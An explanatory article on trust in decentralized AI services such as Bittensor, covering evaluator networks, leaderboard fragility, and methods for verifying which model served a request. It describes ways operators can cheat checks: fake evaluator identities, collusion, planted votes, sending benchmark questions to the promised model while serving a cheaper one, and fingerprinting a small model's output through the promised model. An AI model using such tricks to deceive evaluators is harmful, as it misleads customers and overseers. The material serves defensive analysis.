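# Trust and safety guarantees for decentralized AI services: what decentralization adds and which attacks it opens

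## What is a decentralized AI service, and whom must its users trust?

A decentralized AI service is an online service in which many independent parties, instead of one company, run AI models, judge the results or keep the accounts. For example, the owner of a gaming computer might use it to answer requests that would otherwise go to a large data center, strangers might score the answers, and software might pay all of them according to a shared record. The idea borrows from Bitcoin, the digital currency that let people who did not know one another keep common accounts without a bank. Supporters want to decentralize AI because a few large providers set the prices, the usage limits and the choice of models, while many privately owned graphics processors sit idle for much of the day (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*).

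Supporters also argue that evaluation and auditing should be more transparent and harder to corrupt when many parties do the testing and a public record holds their scores. When one company runs a model, tests it and publishes the results, outsiders have to take the company's word. Whether decentralized testing has these advantages depends on who does it, what the testers earn from it and what stops them from lying.

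### One request, two services

Suppose a small publisher wants a language model to summarize a long manuscript. With an ordinary commercial service, the publisher picks a model from a company's price list, sends the text and pays according to its length. The company chooses the machine, runs the model, measures the quality of its own product, keeps the log and bills the publisher. The publisher cannot verify from the summary or the invoice which model wrote the summary. It has to trust one company for everything, but it knows who the company is and where to complain.

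In a decentralized service, more parties handle the same request. Lin and Zhang describe one such design, the Open Inference Market ("inference" means running a trained model to get an answer). A *worker*, a participant that runs models for pay, first publishes a signed quote stating its hardware, the models it can run and its price. A gateway matches the publisher's request to this worker and signs a job description, which includes the price, the deadline and a digital fingerprint of the exact model. The worker runs the model and returns the summary, and both the worker and the gateway sign a receipt.

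The worker's payment is held for a waiting period, which is seven days in Lin and Zhang's main example. During that time an *evaluator*, a participant paid to score workers or models, may rerun the job and compare the results. A random number determines which jobs are checked. It becomes known only after the receipt is recorded, so a worker cannot behave well only on the jobs that will be checked. If no dispute arises, the worker receives the payment.

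In many networks, several evaluators score the same worker, and the network combines their scores into a single *consensus score* that determines the worker's pay. Scores and payments go onto a *ledger*, a shared record, usually a blockchain, that no single participant can alter unnoticed. Payment is often in *tokens*, units of digital money that exist as entries on the ledger, although Lin and Zhang's design doesn't require them.

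The publisher now relies on several strangers instead of one named supplier, and one of them, the worker's owner, can read the manuscript. This is why Lin and Zhang would at first send outside workers a job only if its customer has explicitly agreed. Most of the summaries will also go unchecked, because checking one takes about as much computation as producing it again. Bitcoin avoids this problem because its puzzles take enormous computation to solve and almost none to verify, so every participant can check everything.

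### Three jobs that can be split up

Running the model, evaluating the work and keeping the record are separate jobs, and a service can open one to outsiders while a company keeps the other two. Lin and Zhang further divide record-keeping into writing the history and releasing the money. Their live example, a network named BeeNet, lets outsiders do only the first job, running the model. Independent owners can contribute graphics processors, but BeeNet's operator reruns the jobs it wants to check, and the accounts still depend on the operator's honesty. Even this openness is hard to confirm from outside. Lin and Zhang worked from the operator's own public pages, and all 32 requests they sent in October 2026 returned the same hardware label, so they could not learn from the trial how outsiders' machines behave.

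Bittensor was the largest decentralized AI project by market value when Lui and Sun (2025) studied it in *Bittensor Protocol*. Workers, called miners, do their work off the blockchain in "subnets", where evaluators, called validators, score it. The blockchain records who takes part, combines the scores and pays out tokens, according to Bittensor's *The network*. Each subnet is a separate market for one kind of work, such as generating images or serving language models, and has room for 256 participants by default. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026), whose author co-owns a project on Bittensor, reports that in March 2026 the network had 128 active subnets and paid out about $1.2 million a day, and that its main token, TAO, had a total value of about $3.4 billion. Those figures overstate how much work the network was buying, because 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying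 at least 99% of the rewards meant for workers on April 16, 2026, according to *State of Bittensor* (2026), a report by the trading firm FalconX.

Bittensor pays evaluators as well as workers. Evaluators as a group long received 41% of each subnet's payout, the same share as workers, and the subnet's owner received 18%. Bittensor's *Releases* shows that owners have been able to change the split within limits since October 2026. Payments this large give people a reason to become evaluators even if they don't intend to evaluate anything.

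The third job is still centralized. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, only approved computers can add entries to Bittensor's ledger, and the Rao Foundation, which develops the core software, runs them. Anyone can join a *permissionless* network without approval, while a *permissioned* network identifies its members and admits them. Bittensor combines the two, since anyone who pays the registration price can become a worker but only approved computers can write to the ledger. Outsiders can read the chain and would notice a rewritten entry, but they can't add an entry that the approved computers leave out.

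Becoming an evaluator requires *stake* as well as a registration fee. Stake is tokens that a participant locks up. It may give the participant voting weight, and the participant may forfeit it for misconduct. *Slashing* means taking some or all of a participant's stake as a penalty. On Bittensor, the participants with the most stake behind them get permission to score, and their scores count in proportion to that stake.

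### Four things a user may want guaranteed

The publisher first wants to know that the promised model ran. A centralized provider can break this promise alone through *model substitution*, which means running a cheaper or altered model instead of the promised one and keeping the savings. Lin and Zhang cite documented cases in paid markets for model access. A worker in a decentralized network has the same motive, but it must also get past the evaluators. It can do so if they don't check that job, can't tell the two models apart, or take a share of the savings. So two parties must fail instead of one, unless the same party controls both the worker and the evaluators. Technical methods of proving which model ran can reduce reliance on the evaluators' word.

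A worker can run the promised model and still return a useless summary, so somebody has to judge the output itself. The guarantee of quality fails if evaluators with enough votes to move the consensus score lie, or if they share a blind spot, such as a preference for long answers over accurate ones. Some services don't need such judgments. A network that rents out disk space can demand a cryptographic proof that a file is still there, and Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, a page of the project's technical documentation, names Filecoin as one that does. No such proof exists for text and images generated on demand. The same page says colluding evaluators are harder to detect for such work, because judgments of quality are subjective and honest evaluators also disagree.

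A user may also rely on an *auditor's* verdict that a model is safe or fair. An auditor tests a deployed model as a whole, whereas an evaluator is paid to score work as it comes in. The verdict can be false because the auditor lies, because whoever publishes the findings leaves out the bad ones, or because the provider shows the auditor a cleaned-up model and gives the public another. This last deception is called *fairwashing* when it makes an unfair model appear fair. A company that audits itself can do any of these without help. Independent auditors make lying less likely, and a public ledger makes omissions easier to spot. Neither helps when the provider shows auditors a cleaned-up model, because honest auditors can report accurately on a model that customers never use.

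The last guarantee is that the service stays available, which can fail even if everyone is honest. One company's outage, bankruptcy or decision to drop a customer is enough to end a centralized service, whereas a network can keep copies of a model on many machines. Lin and Zhang give the example of three home computers that each work 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all three are off at once is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, so the service would be up 99.9% of the time. But neighbors share a power grid and tend to switch off their computers at the same hours, so Lin and Zhang want networks to publish measured completion rates instead of such estimates. Extra workers also don't help when a part they all share fails, such as the only gateway. On Bittensor, Blockworks reports, any two of three keyholders can pause the blockchain, however many workers are online.

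### False names, secret deals and unearned pay

Most of these guarantees depend on evaluators, and a group of evaluators can fail in several ways. In a *Sybil attack*, one party gains influence by posing as many participants. If a network gives every evaluator one vote, a person who registers under four names has four votes. Registering extra names takes almost no effort, since an identity in these networks is a cryptographic key and software can produce new keys at will. *Collusion* involves separate participants who coordinate their reports to change a result or a payment. For example, two evaluators who each own a worker might agree to give each other's worker top marks. *Free-riding* is collecting the reward for work, including evaluation, without doing it. An evaluator who gives every answer 80 out of 100 without reading any of them is free-riding, and the scores may look plausible when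 most answers are decent.

An operator can use false names to collect pay it hasn't earned. For example, a network might have five honest evaluators, with one vote each, and take the median (middle) score as its consensus. An operator who owns a bad worker then registers ten evaluators. The honest five read the worker's summaries and score them 20 out of 100, while the operator's ten give 95 without reading them. The median is now 95, and even the average would be 70. If all evaluators earn the same fee, the operator collects two thirds of the fees for no evaluation, plus the pay of a worker that should have earned little. A network that fines evaluators for straying from the consensus would also fine the honest five. Ten separate people who agreed to do the same would produce the same scores and fees, so a defense against false names does not by itself protect against collusion.

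Counting votes by stake removes the advantage of extra names, because 100 tokens carry the same weight under one name as split among ten. A party that holds most of the tokens can still outvote everyone else under its own name.

### Three kinds of guarantee

In this field, the word "guaranteed" covers promises of very different strength. A *cryptographic guarantee* rests on mathematics. For example, a digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a receipt, and forging one would take a stolen key or a breakthrough in codebreaking. The guarantee holds even if every other participant is dishonest, but it covers only a narrow fact, such as who signed what. A score with a valid signature can still be dishonest, and the ledger will preserve it as securely as an honest one.

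An *honest-majority guarantee* holds as long as honest participants together control more than half of the resource the network counts, such as computing power in Bitcoin or stake in Bittensor. Bittensor's documentation describes its scoring rule as resilient "when majority stake is honest". No one can verify this condition by inspecting the software, because it is an assumption about people. The protection fails abruptly, since a dishonest group that may achieve little with 40% of the votes can set the result with 51%.

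An *economic guarantee* holds when a worker can expect to lose more money by cheating than it gains. Suppose a worker saves $1 by substituting a cheaper model, evaluators check one job in ten, and a check exposes half of all substitutions. The worker then has a 5% chance of getting caught, so the penalty must exceed $20 to make honesty the better choice. Lin and Zhang base their design on this principle, and contrast its reliance on "the cost of being caught" with Bitcoin's reliance on a majority of computing power. They assume that the worker cares about money and has nothing else to gain from cheating. A worker that can sell the prompts it reads may find cheating worthwhile at the same penalty, and a saboteur may not mind the loss.

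An economic guarantee also needs somebody to decide whether cheating took place, and who decides can change what kind of guarantee it is. Bittensor lets a subnet hold part of a worker's registration price as a deposit, though this option is off by default. In an example from Bittensor's *Registration collateral*, a worker pays 10 TAO, of which 2 are lost for good and 8 are locked, then released gradually as the worker earns rewards. Evaluators, not the chain, judge whether a worker is cheating. If they conclude that it is, they stop scoring it, its earnings stop, and the rest of its deposit stays frozen. This economic penalty works only if evaluators with most of the stake are honest and attentive. Inattentive evaluators will let a cheat earn its deposit back, and dishonest ones could freeze a good worker's deposit. Nobody receives the frozen money, but an evaluator with a rival worker on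 the same subnet would still gain from the exclusion. Under the rules of Lium, a Bittensor subnet for renting computing power, evaluators supply the evidence but the subnet's owner has the final say on seizing a deposit, so the penalty there depends on a single party's honesty.

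## What does a network of evaluators add to a single evaluator?

Many people compare AI models on leaderboards, which are public rankings that a single organization usually runs. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns these votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased versions of a model and made only the best one public. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

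Publishing the best of many scores inflates a ranking even when all the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the highest of 27 identical models will score about 20 points above its true level. Arena replied that the real advantage was about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it fades as new votes come in. It also denied favoring large companies. Several of the study's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena pointed out that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, still lets providers test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. If Arena tested a model before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes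 arrive.

First place can also depend on very few votes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena's data changed which model ranked first. The data held 57,477 votes, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both removed votes, a visitor had preferred a much lower-ranked model to one of the two leaders. Simulations in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) suggest that planted votes can raise a model's rank.

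Supporters of decentralized evaluation expect it to provide a public record that nobody can quietly edit, less dependence on one evaluator's honesty, more kinds of tests, and steadier scores. For example, *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a central auditor as a single point of failure whose hidden work erodes public trust, and proposes "tamper-proof leaderboards" run by a network. Each of the four claims needs a separate test, because a network can provide one benefit without the others.

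### What a ledger proves

A signed score of 82 on a ledger proves who submitted it and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the evaluator ran the test, that the model earned 82 points or that the test measured anything useful.

Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, built a ledger for AI judges, which are language models that score other models' answers. They wanted the judges to score each answer without knowing which model wrote it. In their pilot of 58 questions, some judges changed their scores when they learned which model had written the answer. One judge, GLM 5.1, raised its scores for a model called Sarvam M by seven points on questions about the geopolitics of computer chips. But the samples were small, and the pilot compared so many pairs of judge and answering model that a few large differences would turn up by chance.

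In the first step of the procedure, the judge's software combines the score with a secret random number and posts a *hash* of the two, a short digital fingerprint that would change if either did. The answering model reveals its identity only after the hash is posted. In the second step, the judge's software publishes the score and the secret number, and a program on the ledger checks that they match the hash. A match proves that the judge didn't change its score after the model's name was revealed, but not that the judge was unaware of the name beforehand, because the judge's own software is what withholds the name, and whoever runs that software could change it.

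A ledger also holds only what somebody submits. A company could test 27 versions elsewhere and record only the best one, which would make the ledger accurate but misleading. Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard publish every score, including those of private versions, and allow no retractions. Once a test is registered, a ledger would make it hard to break that rule in secret. But if the test questions are public, a company can run the test on its own computers first, and the ledger won't show the failed attempts.

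Arena has made its ranking software public but releases only a fraction of its data. Since two votes can decide first place, an outsider with only a fraction of the votes can't be sure which model should be first. A complete ledger of votes would let anyone recompute the ranking, but planted votes would still count the same as honest ones.

A single evaluator can also make tampering visible. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes an exam run by one organizer, who publishes a hash of the encrypted questions in advance. When the questions are released after the exam, anyone who kept the hash can check that the organizer didn't swap them. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes audits inside *trusted hardware*, processors that can produce signed evidence of which program they ran. This lets one auditor provide evidence for a result without exposing the model or the test data, although everyone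 has to trust the hardware's maker. A network's ledger adds protection against deletion, because many parties hold copies and the organizer can't remove an inconvenient result and deny that it existed, as it could if the result were only on its own website.

### Open tests and hidden tests

A public record is more convincing if outsiders can repeat the test behind it. To do that they need the questions, but published questions tend to end up in the text developers use to train new models. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test because they increasingly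 reflected how much of it a model had already seen. The effect also appears in math. Cruz and Aji cite an experiment in which researchers wrote new school math problems in the style of a well-known open test, and some models' accuracy dropped by up to 13%.

Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. When OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its models often failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. A solution could pass one task only if it contained a function named "get_annotation", which the instructions never mentioned. OpenAI recommended switching to a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken. If all the tasks had been secret, users would have had to rely on the test's owner to find the flaws and admit them.

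Hidden tests are harder to train on, but they require more trust in the evaluator. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts even Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator, because part of its evaluation process is hidden. The questions also can't always be kept secret. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that testing a model that runs only on its owner's servers requires sending the questions there.

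A network can make a hidden test harder to keep secret, because every evaluator who runs it needs the questions. If 20 evaluators each have a 2% chance of leaking them, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. *DEP* (2026) presents a protocol that reduces what evaluators can leak by keeping each benchmark's answers and scoring software on a server, where users can't access them. Its developers had adapted more than 60 benchmarks by February 2026. Users still have to trust whoever runs the server to grade honestly.

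Another remedy is to keep the questions secret only until a test is retired. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) presents PeerBench, a system in which many contributors write their own tests. Each contributor commits to a test with a hash and runs it on the registered models, while reviewers see small random samples. When the system retires a test, it publishes the questions, answers, scores and reviews so that anyone can check them for errors or favoritism.

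Cheng and colleagues explain that the fairest comparison would give all models the same unseen questions at the same moment and then discard those questions. Such an exam requires a constant supply of good new questions, and companies have to wait for the next one to be held. PeerBench's prototype instead scores a new model immediately, on questions that earlier models may already have received. A company that saved those questions could train its next model on them. Cruz and Aji choose the simultaneous exam and also require companies to freeze their models before anyone reveals the questions. Their plan relies on one central organizer, and PeerBench also relies on a central server to authenticate uploads, assign reviewers and publish the rankings.

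PeerBench's many contributors could cover languages, professions and unusual tasks that one research team would miss. This is a good reason to have many contributors, but they don't need to share control of the system. Chatbot Arena gets its questions from the public, while one company runs the site. A network also covers no more subjects than a single evaluator if all its evaluators run the same programming test. Nor do more contributions always make a ranking harder to change. On MT-bench, a test with 80 carefully written questions and expert graders, the top model changed only after 92 of the 3,355 judgments (2.7%) were removed, according to The Decoder. On Chatbot Arena, the figure was 0.003%.

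### Five evaluators with the same blind spot

A central evaluator who lies can report any score, but a network can limit the effect of a dishonest evaluator. If the consensus is the median of five scores and three evaluators are honest, the other two can't move it outside the range of the honest scores.

Honest mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose five evaluators each decide whether an answer is acceptable, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the probability is

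10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or 0.86%.

If five evaluators each err on 10% of answers, independently of one another, their majority vote makes fewer than one tenth as many errors as one of them alone. But suppose a shared flaw, such as a faulty answer key, misleads all five on 5% of the answers. The vote is then wrong on all of those answers, and adding even a thousand evaluators with the same flaw can't bring its error rate below 5%. If each evaluator still errs 10% of the time overall and the rest of the errors are independent, the majority of five is wrong about 5.1% of the time, six times the rate under full independence.

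AI judges share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven model families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such pair.

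Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would supply as much information as the nine did. The formula is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With a correlation of 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same sort would never raise that above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the majority 77.7%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so the error rates don't carry over to easier work. A network also may not know in advance which judge is best, and a vote at least avoids the risk of picking a bad one.

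Choosing different AI judges helps less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or the wording of the instructions didn't remove the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Evaluators in a network are therefore not independent if they all use the same AI judge, even if they are strangers in different countries.

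Evaluators that use the same test share its errors, just as evaluators that use the same judge do. If every member of a network had run SWE-bench Verified, they would all have rejected correct programs for lacking a function name that the task description didn't mention, and the ledger would have recorded strong agreement on those wrong verdicts.

### Steadier scores

The main experimental evidence that decentralized evaluation gives steadier scores comes from *InfiCoEvalChain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). In its design, evaluators put up stake and submit sealed scores so that they can't copy one another. They share a fixed reward of 100 tokens per task, with larger shares going to evaluators whose scores are closer to the median.

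Yang and colleagues first measured how much scores vary in ordinary testing by running each model ten times on one machine, with small changes in settings. On HumanEval, a programming test, the average *standard deviation* of a model's ten scores was 1.67 points, so a typical run landed a point or two from the model's average. The scores of the leaderboard's ten best models had a standard deviation of only 0.91, so one run per model could easily put them in the wrong order. The same was true of a school math test and a graduate-level science test. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, scores varied more between the leading models than between repeated runs of one model.

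For the decentralized version, the researchers used three kinds of graphics processor and varied settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. They also split the test questions into portions of similar difficulty. Each decentralized score was the average of ten such results. Across ten of these scores per model, the reported standard deviation on HumanEval fell from 1.67 to 0.28.

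A single evaluator could have achieved much of that fall by averaging repeated runs. The comparison was uneven, because each decentralized score was an average of ten results while each centralized score came from one run. Averaging ten independent runs divides the standard deviation by the square root of ten, about 3.16, so a single evaluator could reduce its standard deviation from 1.67 to 0.53, which is about four fifths of the reported improvement. Averaging 36 runs could reduce it to 0.28.

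The detailed HumanEval results for five of the models are close to what averaging alone would predict:

| Model | Standard deviation of single centralized runs | Expected after averaging ten runs | Reported for decentralized averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.92 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| InternLM-3-8B | 1.38 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.63 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 2.07 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
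| Qwen-3-14B | 1.60 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The reported values average 0.51, compared with an expected 0.61, and none is as low as the headline figure of 0.28. Yang and colleagues also mistakenly report that the standard deviation for Qwen-2.5-7B on the school math test fell from 0.91 to 0.13. The ten centralized scores they list have a standard deviation of only 0.16, so there was little variation to reduce.

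A steadier score may also be less relevant. Qwen-3-14B averaged 54.7 points on LiveCodeBench in the centralized runs but 43.5 in the decentralized ones, a difference far too large to be chance. Changing the settings or splitting up the test evidently changed what the score measured. A customer who will run the model with one fixed group of settings needs the score for those settings, but an average over varied conditions may be more useful for a model that people will run on many machines in many ways. A single evaluator can also produce that average by renting different processors and changing the settings between runs.

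Yang and colleagues also miscalculate how many runs a reliable score requires. Their formula is *n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the margin of error and 1 − δ is the confidence level. For a margin of 0.04 and 80% confidence, they get about 28 runs, but the formula gives ln(10) / 0.0032, or about 720. With 28 runs, the margin would be about 0.20, or 20 points on a 100-point test. The formula is very cautious because it allows for results anywhere between complete failure and complete success, while scores from full runs of a test vary much less. A formula in the paper's appendix suits the purpose better. By that formula, distinguishing two models whose true HumanEval scores differ by one point takes about 22 runs of each at 95% confidence, if single runs have a standard deviation of 1.67 points. One well-funded laboratory could do that in an afternoon, or a network could share the cost.

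The experiment provides no evidence that its evaluators were independent parties. The researchers chose the processors and settings themselves to "simulate the complexity of decentralized environments", and they describe the payments as a simulation of a blockchain-based reward system. They had built a working platform but not yet released it to the public. Their results therefore come from different machines directed by one team. Strangers with money at stake might lie, copy or all choose the same low-effort shortcut, and an experiment without them can't measure how often they would.

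## How can a user tell that the promised model was run?

A leaderboard score helps a customer only if the model that was scored also answers the customer's requests. A provider can save money by substituting a smaller model, which needs less computing power for each answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises a Llama model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but runs the 70-billion version. A less visible way to save is *quantization*, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits, for example in 8 bits instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and often runs faster, while its answers barely change.

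### Why reading the answers isn't enough

Cai and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell a quantized copy of a model from the original by its text. They trained classifiers on thousands of answers from four models and two quantized copies of each. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about as often as guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier and reached about 98% on unrelated models and about 80% on larger and smaller models of one family. So text can be used to detect a swap to a clearly different model, but probably not a subtler swap, such as to a quantized copy, which a careful cheat would choose.

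Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. The models Cai and colleagues questioned could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of questions about size or quantization got a reliable answer. A worker can also add a hidden instruction telling the model to give another name. Standard tests come closer to working, but the differences in score are tiny. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, one 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. A worker that recognizes well-known test questions can also send those to the promised model and everything else to a cheaper one.

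A service can also hide a substitute model by using it for only some requests. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a batch of a service's answers with a batch from a trusted copy of the promised model. When only 20% of the answers came from a substitute, the test flagged the service about one time in 20, roughly as often as it would flag an honest one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a newer test, for services that resell access to other companies' models, that is meant to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. It still needs a trusted source of answers from each promised model.

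A user can't reliably check the model by comparing its answers word for word with those of a trusted copy, even with the randomness in its word choice turned off. When Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two models, the answers from commercial services never matched their own exactly. Rounding is one likely reason. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they calculate at the same time, and different chips and programs split them differently, so two machines that both run the promised model can get slightly different numbers. Occasionally the difference changes a word, which may change everything after it.

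Some services also report *log probabilities*, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. These are far more sensitive to a change of model than the text is, though they also vary slightly between machines. To check them, the customer needs log probabilities from a trusted copy of the model, and the provider can withhold its own. Four of the 11 services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not offer log probabilities.

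### Fingerprints of the computation

A better check is to examine the numbers the model computes internally. A language model generates text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers called *activations*, one layer after another. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. Another model will produce quite different numbers even when it generates the same token.

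Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, turn these numbers into a short fingerprint:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the worker's software picks out the 128 largest activations in the last layer.
2. It calculates a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, with an activation's position as *x* and its value as *y*. The polynomial's coefficients take up 256 bytes, and two more bytes hold a number needed to decode the positions. The total is 258 bytes, against 262,000 for the full lists.
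3. An evaluator with its own copy of the model feeds the finished text through it, recalculates the activations and compares them with the fingerprint.

Checking a text takes much less time than generating it, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to generate them one by one. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes how volunteers' machines helped to train a reasoning model, reports that checking is up to 100 times faster than generation. Its evaluators used TOPLOC to check the machines' output and separately checked how the machines chose their tokens. They could reduce the work further by checking only randomly selected batches.

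The comparison has to tolerate rounding errors. Ong and colleagues use the largest activations because rounding affects small numbers more. Computers store each activation in a form like scientific notation, with an exponent for its rough size and further digits for the detail. TOPLOC allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ, and also limits how much the further digits can differ.

In the tests, honest reruns on two kinds of graphics processor and with three versions of a key piece of software stayed under this limit, with at most 28 mismatches. Substituting one of the four tested models for another always produced at least 125 mismatches, and adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos in every answer produced at least 67. TOPLOC therefore accepted every honest rerun and caught every change. This perfect record is less surprising because Ong and colleagues set the limits after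 studying the errors in some of the same tests.

The method is weakest at distinguishing a model running in the usual 16-bit format from the same model in an 8-bit format, where text-based tests also fail. Ong and colleagues found only a small margin between the two. They think an evaluator might need the same hardware and software as the worker to tell them apart reliably.

A worker can also write the answer with a small model, then run the finished text through the promised model once to get a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. A valid fingerprint is therefore evidence only that the promised model processed the answer, which takes less computing time than writing it.

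The customer also has to trust the evaluator that does the comparison. The evaluator needs the model's parameters and the customer's prompt, so a publisher whose prompt contains a confidential manuscript would be showing it to another outside party. Customers of a closed model can't do the check themselves because the company won't share the parameters.

### Running the job again

A network can guard against a dishonest evaluator by using several. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which each worker holds a slice of a model. After a worker does its part of an answer, several evaluators with the same slice recalculate its activations from the finished text. Each evaluator submits a sealed verdict and a hash of its results. Once these are in, the system draws random positions at which the evaluators must reveal their results. An evaluator that approved the answer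 without doing the work won't have the right results and can lose its stake. A central scheduler assigns the jobs, but anyone can verify that it drew the roles at random.

Wang and colleagues estimate that checking an answer takes about 1% as much computation as generating it. In their timings for a 7-billion-parameter model, the figure was 2.6%, with 33 milliseconds of checking for 1,278 milliseconds of generation. Each additional evaluator also has to do its own calculation. The check seems able to detect at least some quantization. When an Apple computer rechecked work from an Nvidia graphics processor, 1,240 of 3,584 activations matched exactly, compared with only 29 when the Nvidia processor ran a quantized copy. But this test covered a single model, and other kinds of quantization may change the activations less.

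The original paper's main claim is that the system is secure if just one evaluator is honest, a much weaker assumption than an honest majority. The evaluators vote, and the network accepts an answer if at least half of them approve it. A lone honest evaluator can overturn the vote only by submitting a *zero-knowledge proof* of the error, a mathematical proof that others can check without redoing the work. Such proofs take a lot of computation, so the guarantee holds only if the honest evaluator can produce one and has a reason to do so.

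A later version of the paper mostly assumes an honest majority in the whole pool of evaluators instead. A small committee can still have a dishonest majority by chance. If 30% of a large pool is dishonest, about 16% of random committees of five will have one. The revised design lets a rejected worker appeal to a larger committee, which protects honest workers from dishonest evaluators. It protects customers less, because a worker whose bad answer was accepted won't appeal.

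Gensyn, which builds a network for machine learning, has a method that needs only one honest participant and no such proof. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. Its software, RepOps, makes every processor add numbers in the same order, so two honest workers with different graphics processors get identical results. RepOps also fixes the random numbers, so each job has only one correct output.

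The customer gives the same job to two or more workers. If their outputs match, the customer accepts the result. If not, a referee finds out who is wrong:

1. Each worker sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in its calculation, such as a multiplication of two tables of numbers.
2. The referee compares the hashes in order and stops at the first operation where they differ.
3. If the workers used the same inputs but got different outputs, the referee repeats that single operation. The worker whose output doesn't match the referee's is wrong.

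Training a model can take thousands of steps, so in a dispute about training, the referee first uses saved snapshots of the model to find the step where the workers' results diverged. Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, so the customer's own computer could be the referee. Arun and colleagues also hope to use a program on a ledger as the referee, but the common blockchain software they consider doesn't natively support this kind of arithmetic.

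Because the results have to be identical, this method also rules out the small changes that a tolerance might let through, but it slows computation. On an Nvidia A100, RepOps added 58% to the running time of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 98% to that of an 8-billion-parameter one. On an older T4 processor, it more than tripled the smaller model's running time. With two workers, the 8-billion-parameter model takes about four times as much processor time as one ordinary run. The ratio in practice is probably higher, because Arun and colleagues measured against a 32-bit format and most services use faster 16-bit ones. In February 2025, RepOps supported only the 32-bit format and one graphics processor at a time, which ruled out the largest models.

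At least one of the chosen workers must be honest, because if all of them return the same wrong output, no dispute arises and the customer accepts it. Arun and colleagues therefore want workers who are unlikely to collude and don't share a data center.

### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets the customer verify which model was run without relying on an honest second worker. The provider first publishes a *commitment* to the model, a short code that ties it to one exact set of parameters. When the provider answers a request, its software records the calculation, turns it into a very large set of equations, and condenses these into a proof that the customer's computer can check without the parameters. The check uses random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose underlying protocol has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance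 of error.

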